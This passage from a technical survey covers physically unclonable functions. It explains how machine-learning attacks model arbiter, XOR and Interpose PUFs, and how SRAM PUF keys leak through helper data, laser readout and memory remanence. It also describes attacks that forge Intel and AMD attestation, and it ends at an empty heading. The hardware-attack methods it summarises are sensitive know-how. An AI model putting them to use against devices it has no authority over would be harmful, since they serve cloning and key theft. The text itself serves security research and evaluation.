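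An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible challenges. A chip that answered a million per second would need about 585,000 years to answer them all. An attacker who borrows the chip for a week can therefore record only a tiny fraction of its responses, and the verifier's next challenge will almost certainly be one the attacker hasn't recorded.

That argument is correct, but it only rules out an attacker who looks up answers in a table. A straight line contains infinitely many points, but anyone who knows two of them can calculate the rest. Whether an attacker can similarly calculate a PUF's answers from a few known ones depends on how many numbers determine its behaviour.

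### Why 65 numbers are enough

Let *D*ᵢ be the upper signal's delay minus the lower signal's delay after stage *i*. If the signals go straight through the stage, the difference changes by some small amount *a*ᵢ. If they cross, the leading signal moves to the other path, so the difference changes sign, and the stage then adds a different small amount *b*ᵢ. The factor 1 − 2*c*ᵢ equals +1 when the challenge bit *c*ᵢ is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so one formula covers both cases:

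*D*ᵢ = (1 − 2*c*ᵢ)·*D*ᵢ₋₁ + (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)/2 + (1 − 2*c*ᵢ)·(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)/2

A delay that arises early in the circuit changes sign at every later crossing. By the end it has been multiplied by the factors of all the stages that follow. Applying the formula *n* times and collecting the terms gives

*D*ₙ = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ + *w*ₙ₊₁, where *φ*ᵢ = (1 − 2*c*ᵢ)(1 − 2*c*ᵢ₊₁)…(1 − 2*c*ₙ).

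Each weight *w* is a fixed combination of the delays in one or two neighbouring stages. For example, *w*₁ is (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/2. The arbiter reports only which signal won, so

response = sign(*w*·*φ*(*c*)).

Anyone can calculate *φ*(*c*), a list of +1s and −1s, from the challenge. The chip's only secret is *w*, which has 65 entries when *n* is 64. *w* defines a flat boundary in a 65-dimensional space that separates the challenges that give one response from those that give the other. Finding such a boundary from examples is one of the oldest and easiest problems in machine learning.

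### The first models

Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, introduced PUFs made from ordinary silicon circuits. They placed switched paths in a loop and measured how fast it oscillated. The results were good evidence of uniqueness. Differences between chips were about a hundred times larger than the noise, and the team estimated that ten measurements could tell ten billion chips apart.

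Gassend and colleagues were more cautious about prediction. They assumed that the attacker would have the chip's layout, and considered a mathematical model the most plausible form of attack. They acknowledged that if delays simply add up, an attacker could characterise a plain switched circuit with a number of measurements proportional to its size. When they tested an additive model by measuring all 4,096 paths through a 12-stage circuit, its errors were between 5 and 30 parts per million, about as large as the changes caused by temperature and voltage. They hoped that these errors would build up in longer circuits, and proposed extra components whose delays don't add.

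Later designs replaced the frequency measurement with an arbiter, which is faster but keeps the additive structure. Gassend, his colleague Srinivas Devadas and others published the first successful attack on an arbiter PUF in 2005. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010), which Devadas co-wrote, showed how little data such attacks need. The team simulated arbiter PUFs with random delays and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best fit a set of recorded responses. They then tested the formula on 10,000 new challenges. For a 64-stage PUF, 640 challenge-response pairs gave 95% accuracy, 2,555 gave 99% and 18,050 gave 99.9%. Training took less than a second on a consumer computer. An attacker could collect the largest of these data sets in 18 milliseconds from a chip that answers a million challenges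 a second.

The 640-pair formula is accurate enough to spoof a verifier. In the earlier example, the verifier sent 64 one-bit challenges and allowed six errors, and a formula with 95% accuracy passes that check 96% of the time. The verifier can't solve this by allowing fewer errors, because about 5% of a real arbiter PUF's responses change when its temperature shifts by 45°C. After such a shift, a stricter limit would reject the real chip about as often as the imitation.

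A simulated chip obeys the additive model exactly, which makes it easier to attack than a real one. Rührmair and colleagues therefore flipped some of the training responses at random, and found that the attack still worked if they used three to four times as many pairs. Some of the same researchers then repeated the attacks on manufactured chips and got results very close to those from simulation, which they reported in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*.

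### More chains, more noise

Designers responded by making the formula more complicated. An XOR arbiter PUF runs *k* arbiter PUFs, or chains, on the same challenge and outputs 1 if an odd number of them give 1. The attacker sees only this combined bit, not each chain's output. The number of unknown weights grows only from 65 to 65*k*, and the required data grows roughly in proportion. But logistic regression often gets stuck on a wrong solution and has to restart, and the number of restarts rises steeply with *k*. Rührmair and colleagues' attack took about four minutes for four chains and 31 hours for six. They judged a PUF with eight chains and 512 stages to be manufacturable and beyond the reach of their attacks.

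However, every added chain also makes the chip less reliable. If each chain gives a wrong bit 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the combined bit is wrong 23% of the time with six chains and 33% with ten. Designers therefore can't keep adding chains the way a cryptographer might lengthen a key.

The noise also helps the attacker. A chain gives unstable answers when its two signals finish almost level, so repeating a challenge reveals whether some chain had a close race. In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker showed that this is enough to find the chains one at a time, so the number of responses needed grows only linearly with *k*, the number of chains. Becker concluded that plain XOR arbiter PUFs are unusable in practice, whatever their size. Rührmair and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that repeated measurements might help an attacker in this way, but they hadn't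 tried it. Rührmair later worked on *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels*, which used a chip's power consumption and timing to attack XOR designs.

Becker also attacked a commercial product, a radio tag sold to protect medicines and luxury goods from counterfeiting. Other versions came as smartcards and wristbands, apparently for payments and access control. The maker hadn't published the circuit, but Becker worked it out from software that came with the tags, without opening a chip. The tag put four shuffled versions of each challenge through one 64-stage arbiter PUF and combined the four results. Becker needed less than 200 milliseconds of communication to collect enough data to impersonate the tag with a programmable card that cost under $25.

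The tag's protocol relied on the PUF being predictable. Each tag carried an encrypted copy of its delay parameters, which an authorised reader decrypted and used to calculate the expected responses. This let shops check goods without an internet connection, but it also let every authorised reader make a software copy of any tag it scanned. The tags could therefore have been cloned even if the modelling attack had failed.

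### The Interpose PUF

Phuong Ha Nguyen and colleagues designed a PUF to resist the attacks known by then. They argued in *The Interpose PUF* (2019) that no existing silicon design was at once lightweight, stable and backed by a rigorous security argument. Their design uses an upper and a lower XOR arbiter PUF. The upper PUF answers the challenge, and the circuit inserts that answer as an extra bit in the middle of the same challenge. The lower PUF then answers the longer challenge to produce the final response.

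An attacker who records the chip's inputs and outputs never sees the inserted bit. That bit affects the final response for about half of all challenges, so a model of the lower PUF that ignores it can reach at most 75% accuracy. The hidden bit also disrupts Becker's method. Nguyen's team analysed the main attacks of the time and argued that a design with *x* chains in the upper PUF and *y* in the lower was about as hard to model by ordinary means as an XOR PUF with *y* + *x*/2 chains.

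A year later Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020), in *Splitting the Interpose PUF*, showed that the true figure was closer to the larger of *x* and *y*. With eight chains in each layer, that is eight effective chains instead of twelve. Three of the Interpose PUF's designers, including Nguyen, were co-authors. The new attack modelled the two layers separately. Logistic regression can recover much of the lower layer even when one of its input bits is unknown, and the attacker can use this partial model to infer enough about the inserted bits to start training a model of the upper layer. The hardest cases took 300 million to 750 million simulated pairs and one to eight weeks of computing. A chip answering a million challenges a second would supply that many pairs in 5 to 12.5 minutes.

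The original analysis showed that logistic regression fails when applied to the whole circuit at once, and this remains true. But it considered only existing algorithms, and the attackers wrote a new one. Others later adapted reliability attacks to the Interpose PUF. Li and Zhuang (2024) compared several of these methods in *A Low-Dimension High-Fidelity Reliability Representation for Reliability-based Machine Learning Modeling*, and the best needed far less data than Wisiol's. All the results below are for simulated 64-stage PUFs whose design the attacker knew.

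| Design | Attack | Pairs used | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | Rührmair and colleagues | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| XOR, 4 chains | Rührmair and colleagues | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR, 6 chains | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| XOR, 16 chains | Reliability attack in Li and Zhuang | 1.5 million | 95% | 50 minutes |
| Interpose, 8 + 8 chains | Wisiol and colleagues | 300 million | over 95% | 1 to 8 weeks |
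| Interpose, 8 + 8 chains | Reliability attack in Li and Zhuang | 3 million | 95% | 6 hours |

The reliability attacks repeat each challenge several times, so they need more measurements than the number of pairs suggests.

### Unclonable is not the same as unpredictable

In 2011, Frederik Armknecht and colleagues published a formal framework that defines physical unclonability separately from unpredictability. In the test for physical unclonability, an attacker with limited use of the manufacturing process tries to make a second device whose responses match a given device's to within the noise. In a stricter version, the attacker may be the manufacturer and wins by producing any two matching devices.

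Cryptographers define unpredictability with a game much like the forgery game for signatures:

1. The attacker obtains the responses to *q* challenges, which are random in the weaker version and of the attacker's choosing in the stronger one.
2. The referee picks a new challenge.
3. The attacker predicts the response without access to the device.

If each response is a single bit, a random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction minus ½. A PUF is unpredictable if no attacker within the stated limits has more than a tiny advantage.

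Arbiter PUFs do well by the first definition, since nobody can control the delays of individual transistors finely enough to build an identical chip, but badly by the second, because the attacker's advantage is already 0.45 after 640 pairs. Both can be true because physical uniqueness comes from the many uncontrolled details in a chip, while unpredictability depends on how the circuit combines those details into a response. An attacker needs only a formula that predicts the responses to spoof the chip, so proposals to identify a graphics processor by its timing also have to meet the second definition.

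Gassend and colleagues had already included both ideas in their 2002 definitions, as "manufacturer resistant" and "hard to characterize", but defining these properties doesn't show that any device has them. Cryptographers have since proved protocols secure by assuming that the PUF is ideal, and Becker notes that most existing PUFs don't match these formal models.

### What learning theory can prove

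An attack that works on a few dozen simulated chips might fail on the next one. Learning theory can rule this out. Its standard notion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm must, with a stated high probability, produce a formula with error at most *ε* for any function of a given type.

Varying the 65 weights of an arbiter PUF can produce every possible combination of responses to at most 65 challenges, so the responses to any larger set constrain one another. The number of challenge-response pairs an attacker needs therefore grows only in proportion to *n*/*ε*. Rührmair and colleagues found that about 0.5(*n* + 1)/*ε* pairs were enough in practice, so halving the error takes about twice as much data. Fatemeh Ganji, Shahin Tajik and Jean-Pierre Seifert later proved PAC results for arbiter PUFs and for XOR versions up to a certain number of chains, including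 ones with noisy responses.

These results separate two obstacles for an attacker, getting enough data to determine the weights and having enough computing power to find them. The data obstacle remains small for a large XOR PUF, so any security must come from the difficulty of the computation. A designer who relies on that difficulty is making a hardness assumption, as the designers of lattice cryptography do, but one with a far shorter history of attempts to refute it.

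Designers also can't expect to prove the assumption outright. As Wisiol and colleagues sketch in a footnote, a computer could quickly check a guess at a chip's internal delays against the recorded pairs. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP, and proving that one of them has no fast solution would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. They conclude that, with some exceptions, each PUF design has to be tested again whenever attacks improve.

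### How designers argue for resistance now

Designers often support a new PUF with statistics showing, for example, that its responses pass randomness tests and differ between chips. Fei, Hu and colleagues point out in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (January 2026) that such measures have predicted resistance to machine-learning attacks poorly. They also object to the usual practice of testing a new design against existing attacks. An attack written for an older circuit may fail because nobody has adapted it yet. Their examples include the Interpose PUF and a feed-forward design published in 2020 and broken in 2024.

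Fei and colleagues propose to calculate the attacker's advantage directly. Their program simulates over a million chips of a given design with random delays, groups the chips that give the same responses to a few known challenges, and checks how often the members of a group agree on new ones. In a toy example with three weights, three known responses are enough to predict a fourth with a little over 70% accuracy. The method assumes that the attacker knows the full design, as Kerckhoffs recommended, and doesn't depend on any learning algorithm. They applied it to the CT PUF, a reconfigurable design with no published break, and concluded that the design is not secure because a single known response made other responses slightly predictable.

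The calculation doesn't fully support this conclusion. The method estimates what an attacker with unlimited computing power could infer. By that standard, an ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key fails once the attacker has seen a few blocks of known text, because only one key fits them, even though nobody can search through 2¹²⁸ keys. The grouping also stops working after a small number of pairs. Twenty one-bit responses can form about a million patterns, so a million simulated chips leave roughly one chip per pattern and little to compare. Real attacks use thousands or millions of pairs. The simulated chips are also noiseless, so the method can't detect a weakness to reliability attacks. A low score would therefore show that no attacker could learn much from a handful of noiseless responses, and a high score is a reason to look for an attack.

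Another approach is to replace electrical delays with light. Henderson, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *A Photonic Physically Unclonable Function's Resilience to Multiple-Valued Machine Learning Attacks*, studied an optical circuit that changes the polarisation of a beam depending on tiny flaws. They trained 6,600 neural networks on simulated data, all with nearly the same structure but with challenges and responses written in different number bases. On average, the networks needed about 1,000 challenge-response pairs to predict responses better than chance. With 100,000 pairs, the best combination of bases predicted 94% of response bits. The company Anametric funded the work and employs one of the authors.

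The claim of resilience thus depends on attackers being unable to collect that many pairs. This is plausible for an outsider, because light is harder to eavesdrop on than electrical signals. It is much less plausible for an attacker with custody of the device, who can use the same kind of instrument as the verifier. In the companion paper, *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024), the team spaced the simulated challenges according to the precision of laboratory equipment, which gave 212,929 challenges per device. At one measurement a second, an attacker could record every response in two and a half days and would not need machine learning.

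The networks also had no information about the design. In the team's simulation, each optical component is a 2 × 2 matrix that acts on the light's polarisation. The components that the light passes through combine into a single 2 × 2 matrix of complex numbers, however many there are. The PUF has 24 of these cells, so fewer than 200 real numbers would describe its effect on the light. Converting the light into bits makes those numbers harder to recover than an arbiter PUF's weights. But an attacker who knew the design would start from this structure, so a test that withholds it gives little evidence of how well such an attacker would do.

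Results for other optical PUFs give further reason for caution. In the bachelor's thesis *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, Lachner (2022) attacked a design in which a grid of light sources shines through a material full of scattering particles. The best attack predicted a simulated device's responses almost perfectly, and every model met the thesis's criterion for success on data from a real device. However, Lachner knew of no successful machine-learning attack on the original optical PUF from 2002, in which a laser moves to a different position and angle for each challenge.

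### Limiting what the attacker can collect

Many defenders accept that an arbiter PUF is learnable and try to keep the training data from the attacker. The simplest rule, recommended by Gassend and colleagues, is to use each challenge only once. This stops replays but doesn't prevent modelling, since an eavesdropper who watches ten checks of 64 challenges each has the 640 challenge-response pairs needed for 95% accuracy.

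A controlled PUF offers stronger protection because the chip hashes the raw responses and releases only the result, so an outsider has no raw responses to fit a formula to. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this defeats modelling by anyone who can't read the signals inside the chip. However, a single wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the chip also needs error correction, which makes the circuit larger. An attacker with custody may try to read the raw responses before they are hashed, which is easier than measuring the delays. Gassend and colleagues suggested running the PUF's own wires over the control circuit, so that probing it would change the PUF's behaviour, but they had not yet tested the idea.

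Protocols can also limit how much data an attacker can collect. In a "lockdown" scheme that Meng-Day Yu and colleagues published in 2016, the chip reveals new responses only after the server proves its identity by giving correct responses of its own. The maker can then fix the total number of challenge-response pairs that will ever leave the chip and choose a PUF that nobody can model from so few. "Hard to predict" then means hard to predict from a fixed number of pairs, although this must hold against future algorithms as well as current ones.

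Majority voting, in which the chip answers the same challenge many times internally and outputs the most common response, removes much of the noise that reliability attacks use. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that voting can keep an XOR PUF stable however many chains it has, and that proof still holds. They also said that no attack known at the time could model such a PUF in polynomial time. Li and Zhuang found that existing reliability attacks rarely succeeded against 50 or more votes, then developed a better way to represent the small amount of remaining noise and broke PUFs that used many votes.

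### Designs with a better argument

An attacker cannot model a PUF if each response depends on a separate piece of randomness, because known responses then carry no information about unknown ones. Rührmair's group has proposed building such PUFs from dense grids of tiny electronic components. The attacker would have to record every response, and a deliberately slow readout can make that take too long. The drawback is that the device is comparatively large and can answer only a few challenges in a given time.

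In 2017 Charles Herder and colleagues described a PUF whose security proof assumes that a variant of learning parity with noise is hard to solve. Learning parity with noise, which cryptographers have studied for decades, is a relative of learning with errors in which all the arithmetic is on single bits. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who probes the chip's internal signals, and the circuit is much larger than an arbiter PUF.

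Wisiol and colleagues expect secure designs to emerge eventually, because other cryptographic tools also went through rounds of attack and repair first. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a cipher designer can add rounds of scrambling without making the output less reliable, while every chain added to an XOR arbiter PUF makes its responses noisier. Most of the remaining remedies add digital circuitry, which brings back the cost that arbiter PUFs were meant to avoid. That cost matters for a tag that sells for a few cents. An AI chip has plenty of room for the extra circuitry, but it also has room for an ordinary signature unit, so a strong PUF saves very little. A weak PUF is more useful to the chip's designers, because it is meant to keep the signing key safe.

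## PUFs used to store a secret key

A weak PUF avoids the modelling attacks that defeated arbiter PUFs, because the chip uses the PUF's responses only to rebuild a key and never releases them. The most common kind, the SRAM PUF, needs no new circuit because it uses static random-access memory (SRAM), which nearly every digital chip already contains. NXP and Microsemi chose it for products they announced in 2013.

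### From memory cells to a key

An SRAM cell is a loop of two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. The loop has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. When the power comes on, the cell is in neither state, and tiny differences between its transistors push it towards one. Most cells settle the same way nearly every time, but a cell whose inverters match closely can go either way. Heat, voltage and ageing change how some other cells settle. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues note in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that each cell is largely independent of its neighbours, so there is no pattern for a modelling attack to learn.

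A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to remove the noise. It does this with a fuzzy extractor, which relies on an error-correcting code. The code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in many places, so a decoder can recover a codeword after a few of its bits have flipped.

1. At the factory, the chip reads its start-up pattern *R* and picks a random codeword *C*.
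2. It stores *W* = *R* ⊕ *C*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Engineers call *W* the helper data.
3. At a later start, the chip reads a slightly different pattern *R*′ and computes *R*′ ⊕ *W*. The result equals *C* except in the places where *R*′ differs from *R*.
4. The decoder recovers *C*, the chip computes *R* = *C* ⊕ *W*, and a hash of *R* becomes the key.

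Anyone may be able to read *W*, so it must reveal as little as possible about *R*, as *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) points out.

The usual claim for such a PUF is that no key is present when the power is off. This is largely true, because the cells are then blank and *W* alone isn't enough to compute the key. A key in fuses or flash memory stays in the chip permanently, where someone with a microscope may find it. But the PUF's key does exist while the chip is using it to sign a report or decrypt a file, and an attacker who has the chip can switch it on. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a secret computed from the whole memory array stays in working memory until the device loses power.

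### How much of the key is secret

The secrecy of a PUF key depends on its min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess. If the most likely value of the secret has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. For example, a cell that starts as 1 on 57% of chips has about 0.8 bits of min-entropy.

Suppose a response comes from 127 independent cells with 0.8 bits each. Its min-entropy is 127 × 0.8 = 101.6 bits. Suppose also that the code has 64 message bits, so there are 2⁶⁴ codewords, each 127 bits long. The remaining 63 bits are redundancy, which takes the form of 63 rules that every codeword obeys. One rule might be that positions 1, 5 and 9 contain an even number of 1s. Anyone who counts the 1s in those positions of *W* then learns whether *R* has an even or an odd number there. Each rule can reveal one bit in this way, so the helper data may leak 63 bits, and the guaranteed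 remainder is

101.6 − 63 = 38.6 bits.

If *R* were perfectly random, 127 − 63 = 64 bits of min-entropy would remain, matching the 2⁶⁴ possibilities from which the chip chose *C* at random. Because the cells are biased, the guaranteed min-entropy is 25.4 bits lower, at 38.6 bits. An attacker can test guesses against the device's public key without touching the device. At a billion guesses a second, trying 2⁶⁴ candidates takes 585 years, but trying 2³⁸·⁶ takes seven minutes. The true min-entropy may be higher than 38.6 bits, but the designer can't rely on that.

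Combining four blocks of cells on a chip would guarantee 154.4 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. This stops working if the cells are so biased that each has less than about 0.5 bits of min-entropy. The possible leak is then as large as the min-entropy, so adding blocks doesn't guarantee any secret bits.

Better error correction also reduces secrecy. A standard code with these dimensions corrects ten errors. If each cell has a 5% chance of starting with the wrong value, the chip fails to rebuild its key on about 5% of starts. With a code of the same length that corrects 15 errors, the chip fails only about once in 1,600 starts, but the code has only 36 message bits, so the secrecy guarantee falls to 10.6 bits.

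Designers can reduce this leakage by using only the most stable cells. The Hamming-code design used cells chosen so carefully that the code had to correct only one error. In the example, a 127-bit code of that type would leak at most 7 bits, leaving 94.6 bits. But the chosen cells have to stay stable in the worst conditions the device will meet. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes a different type of fuzzy extractor that needed 30 KiB of helper data to correct four wrong bits and 81 KiB to correct five, which was too much for the small devices it was meant for.

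The list of stable cells is usually public too, so a designer must also argue that it doesn't reveal the cells' values. Imam and colleagues make this argument for their own list. They count only the min-entropy of stable cells, subtract an allowance for the published error-correction data, and describe 128 bits as a target that their hardware meets under stated assumptions. A buyer should expect the same accounting from any PUF maker, because a key's length doesn't show how much entropy it has.

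### Copying the chip and reading the secret

Copying an SRAM PUF means making a second chip whose cells start in the same pattern. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) copied one they had built as a proof of concept. They used a focused ion beam, which cuts away tiny amounts of material, to alter individual transistors in another chip until its cells started in the same pattern. *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), a set of slides by the same group, shows the target beside its clone, whose memory still worked normally.

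The group had to know the target's pattern to copy it. An attacker who knows the pattern and the helper data can already compute the key and imitate the chip on an ordinary computer, so the attacker needs a physical copy only if someone will examine the chip itself.

Nedospasov and colleagues read start-up patterns with a laser shone through the back of the chip. The laser warms one transistor at a time, and the chip's current changes slightly depending on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. The microscopes normally used for this cost $500,000 to $1 million. Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, used the same technique with about $100,000 of equipment. They read individual memory bits in a microcontroller and a complete 256-bit key in a programmable chip, where one scan took seven minutes. The key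 was stored in battery-powered memory, which PUFs are supposed to improve on, and did not come from a PUF.

These results don't transfer directly to an AI chip. The microcontroller's memory cells measured 2.5 by 1.9 micrometres, more than 200 times the area of a cell in the 5-nanometre generation of chips, which includes Nvidia's H100. The programmable chip was more modern, but its key cells were about ten times larger than they needed to be. Smaller cells are harder to distinguish with a laser, but this protection comes from the size of the transistors, so a stored key in cells of the same size would have it too.

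Some attacks don't require opening the chip. Many designs save space by also storing ordinary data in the PUF's memory cells, and memory loses its contents gradually after a power cut. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann showed in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* that an attacker who controls the power supply can exploit this. After very short power cuts, the cells still hold known data, and after longer ones they return to their secret pattern. By comparing the device's behaviour after cuts of slightly different lengths, the attacker can work out the pattern a few cells at a time.

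Oren and colleagues measured this decay on two 65-nanometre test chips with a laboratory pulse generator. Up to about 5% of the cells changed between consecutive steps. For a 128-cell PUF that is six cells, which can be chosen in 5.4 billion ways, few enough for a computer to search. For an 8-kilobyte memory it is more than 3,000 cells, which makes exhaustive search infeasible. A maker can avoid the attack by giving the PUF its own memory, but this loses the saving that made reuse attractive.

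The fuzzy extractor can also leak the key. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) describes attacks that recovered a PUF's key from the power the chip drew while processing the PUF's response.

### Does tampering destroy the secret?

Many descriptions of PUFs also claim that opening the chip would ruin the PUF. For example, Zhang and Qu (2020, *Physical Unclonable Function-based Key Sharing via Machine Learning for IoT Security*) write that tampering "will most likely" damage the tiny structures the key depends on. Helfmeier and colleagues found that researchers usually assume this property and seldom check it. In SRAM PUFs, an attacker can remove as much as 99% of the chip's thickness without changing the response.

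They trace the problem to a conflict between keeping the key stable and detecting tampering. A maker wants the same key in a hot car and a cold warehouse, so engineers choose a PUF that reacts as little as possible to its surroundings, and such a PUF also reacts little to an intruder. An attacker may not even need to touch the PUF. Data must be decrypted before a processor can use it, so an attacker can collect it with a fine probe on the right wire. Helfmeier and colleagues conclude that against such an attacker, the PUF adds only "a layer of obfuscation".

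### Altering the helper data

The calculation of 38.6 bits assumes the attacker only reads the helper data. An attacker with custody may also be able to change it and observe whether the device still works. Suppose the helper data lists which cells to use, and the attacker replaces one cell in the list with another. If the key doesn't change, the two cells hold the same value. Error correction complicates the test, but enough comparisons can reveal the key. In 2014 Jeroen Delvaux and Ingrid Verbauwhede showed that such changes could let an attacker recover some or all of the key in several published designs based on ring oscillators, another type of weak PUF.

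An obvious defence is to include the helper data in the hash that produces the key, so that any change to the data gives a wrong key. Xavier Boyen and colleagues published such a construction in 2005 and proved that it resists an attacker who alters the data. Becker, who cloned the radio tag, found in 2017 that the construction couldn't correct enough errors for practical PUFs. Versions that relaxed its limit on errors could correct enough, but the proof no longer applied to them, and Becker found new attacks on them.

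### The case for weak PUFs

A weak PUF still makes an attacker's work harder. Someone who steals a switched-off chip can't find the key by photographing its fuses. They have to power the chip up and read the key while it is in memory. If the chip erases the key promptly after each use, they may have little time to do so.

The other advantage is that the factory no longer has to install a key generated outside the chip, where a leak could expose a whole batch. In Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, the chip derives its secret from a ring-oscillator PUF at each start, and the manufacturer never learns it. The chip then computes

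software secret = hash(device secret, hash of the first program),

and derives its signing keys from the result. If someone changes the program, the chip gets different keys and can't pass as a device running the approved version. The whole process added less than 1% to the start-up time of the team's prototype.

The factory still has to certify the chip's public key. A dishonest employee could certify a key made on a laptop, and the certificate would look the same as one for a genuine chip. The verifier no longer has to trust the factory to keep a secret, but must still trust it to certify only keys from genuine chips.

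### A chip that doesn't depend on trust in its maker

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes removing that remaining trust too. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the isolated parts of a processor that confidential computing relies on. Some blockchain projects use them to protect money, but have to trust the chip's maker and whoever runs the building it is in. Bellemare wants TEEs that are "crypto-physically secure", meaning their security rests on physics and cryptography. The threat model allows the attacker unlimited skill and resources, and includes a manufacturer who secretly changes the design.

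The proposal combines existing techniques. A PUF would generate a signing key that nobody has ever seen. Masking would split the key into random shares during calculations, so that measurements of the chip's power use don't reveal it. Repeating the calculations would catch errors that an attacker causes. The design would be public, and inspectors would compare microscope images of finished chips with it.

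Bellemare acknowledges that much of this remains unsolved. A PUF identifies a chip but doesn't show that the chip matches its design, because a chip with a back door can be identified just as well. Detailed imaging can destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to test a sample and infer that the rest are the same. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are at an early stage. Masking and repetition slow a chip down, and their overhead for complex computations needs more study. Bellemare also leaves the limits of PUF security for later work, and assumes that reading a powered chip's working memory is infeasible or very hard, which the laser experiments had already shown to be false for some chips.

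Bellemare discusses a PUF whose inventors avoided noise by applying a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one of each pair broke down permanently. Which transistor broke determines a bit of the key, so the key is very stable. But the permanent damage also stores the key on the chip when the power is off. Other researchers located the broken transistors with an electron microscope and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

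Bellemare's one-sentence conclusion is "We have a lot of work to do!" The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies a similar gap in protecting AI models. It notes that current TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries, and recommends developing a sealed module that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them.

### Better than software against whom?

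Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, are more confident. They reviewed published work on protecting AI models in small connected devices, without running tests of their own, and concluded that hardware-anchored methods are essential and software-only methods are easy to bypass. They also state that exact physical cloning of a PUF is infeasible with current technology, although Helfmeier's group produced a clone in 2013. They list the lack of standard threat models and the limited work on connecting PUFs to integrity checks on AI models as open problems. Their own comparison also lacks a threat model, so readers have to test it against one attacker at a time.

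Deriving the decryption key from a PUF does protect an encrypted model from a thief who copies the device's storage, because the copied files are useless on any other machine. If software keeps the key in a file instead, the thief gets it along with the model. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) reviews 37 attempts to provide this protection on devices already in use, using only software to draw a fingerprint from their existing components.

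Hardware helps less against an intruder who takes over the device's software remotely. It can prevent the intruder from copying the key, but the device will still decrypt the model or sign messages if it accepts the intruder's requests as legitimate. A PUF has no particular advantage here over a separate security chip with a stored key. Since both are hardware, a comparison with software-only methods doesn't help a buyer choose between a PUF and a security chip.

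Neither kind of hardware detects a model that was corrupted before its owner recorded the hash. An attacker who has the device and a good laboratory can ignore the PUF and look for the decrypted model in memory. Each chip has its own PUF key, so breaking one doesn't expose the others. But every device of that type may hold the same model, and one copy of the weights is enough to run it anywhere. Researchers have also obtained attestation keys from commercial processors by attacking their memory while the keys were in use.

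## Confidential computing: forging a processor's attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that defeated this protection on Intel and AMD server chips using a small circuit board fitted between the processor and its memory. Intel's engineers had explained in 2021 that the company gave up some security guarantees to protect more memory. The attacks exploited the absence of those guarantees and did not break the encryption algorithm.

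### How the chips protect memory

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes their purpose as separating three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

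All three products combine access rules with encryption. Data inside the processor is unencrypted, but the rules stop other software from reading it. This other software includes the hypervisor, the program the cloud company uses to manage its customers' virtual machines. An encryption engine encrypts data on its way to the memory modules, so a thief who pulls out a module gets only ciphertext.

Encryption keeps the data secret but doesn't by itself prevent changes. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a research project on attacks against confidential computing, explains that SEV-SNP guards against changes with a table recording who owns each page of memory, which the processor uses to reject writes from software that doesn't own the page. A device attached to the memory's wires bypasses the processor, so the table can't block its writes.

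The keys that sign Intel's reports form a chain. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel describe it in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), which the company first published in 2021. For a server with one processor, the chain works as follows.

1. The chip leaves the factory with a root key in its fuses, and Intel keeps a copy.
2. The chip and Intel both derive a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the root key, and Intel issues a certificate for it.
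3. An Intel enclave on the server uses the PCK to certify an attestation key, which a second Intel enclave has generated.
4. The second enclave signs customers' reports with the attestation key.

Anyone who obtains a PCK can therefore certify an attestation key made on a laptop. Both enclaves are programs whose secrets pass through the server's main memory in encrypted form while they run. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker who can read this memory can extract the key and forge reports. AMD's design is less exposed because a separate security processor inside the chip signs the reports with a key it derives from a secret seed.

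### Trading freshness for size

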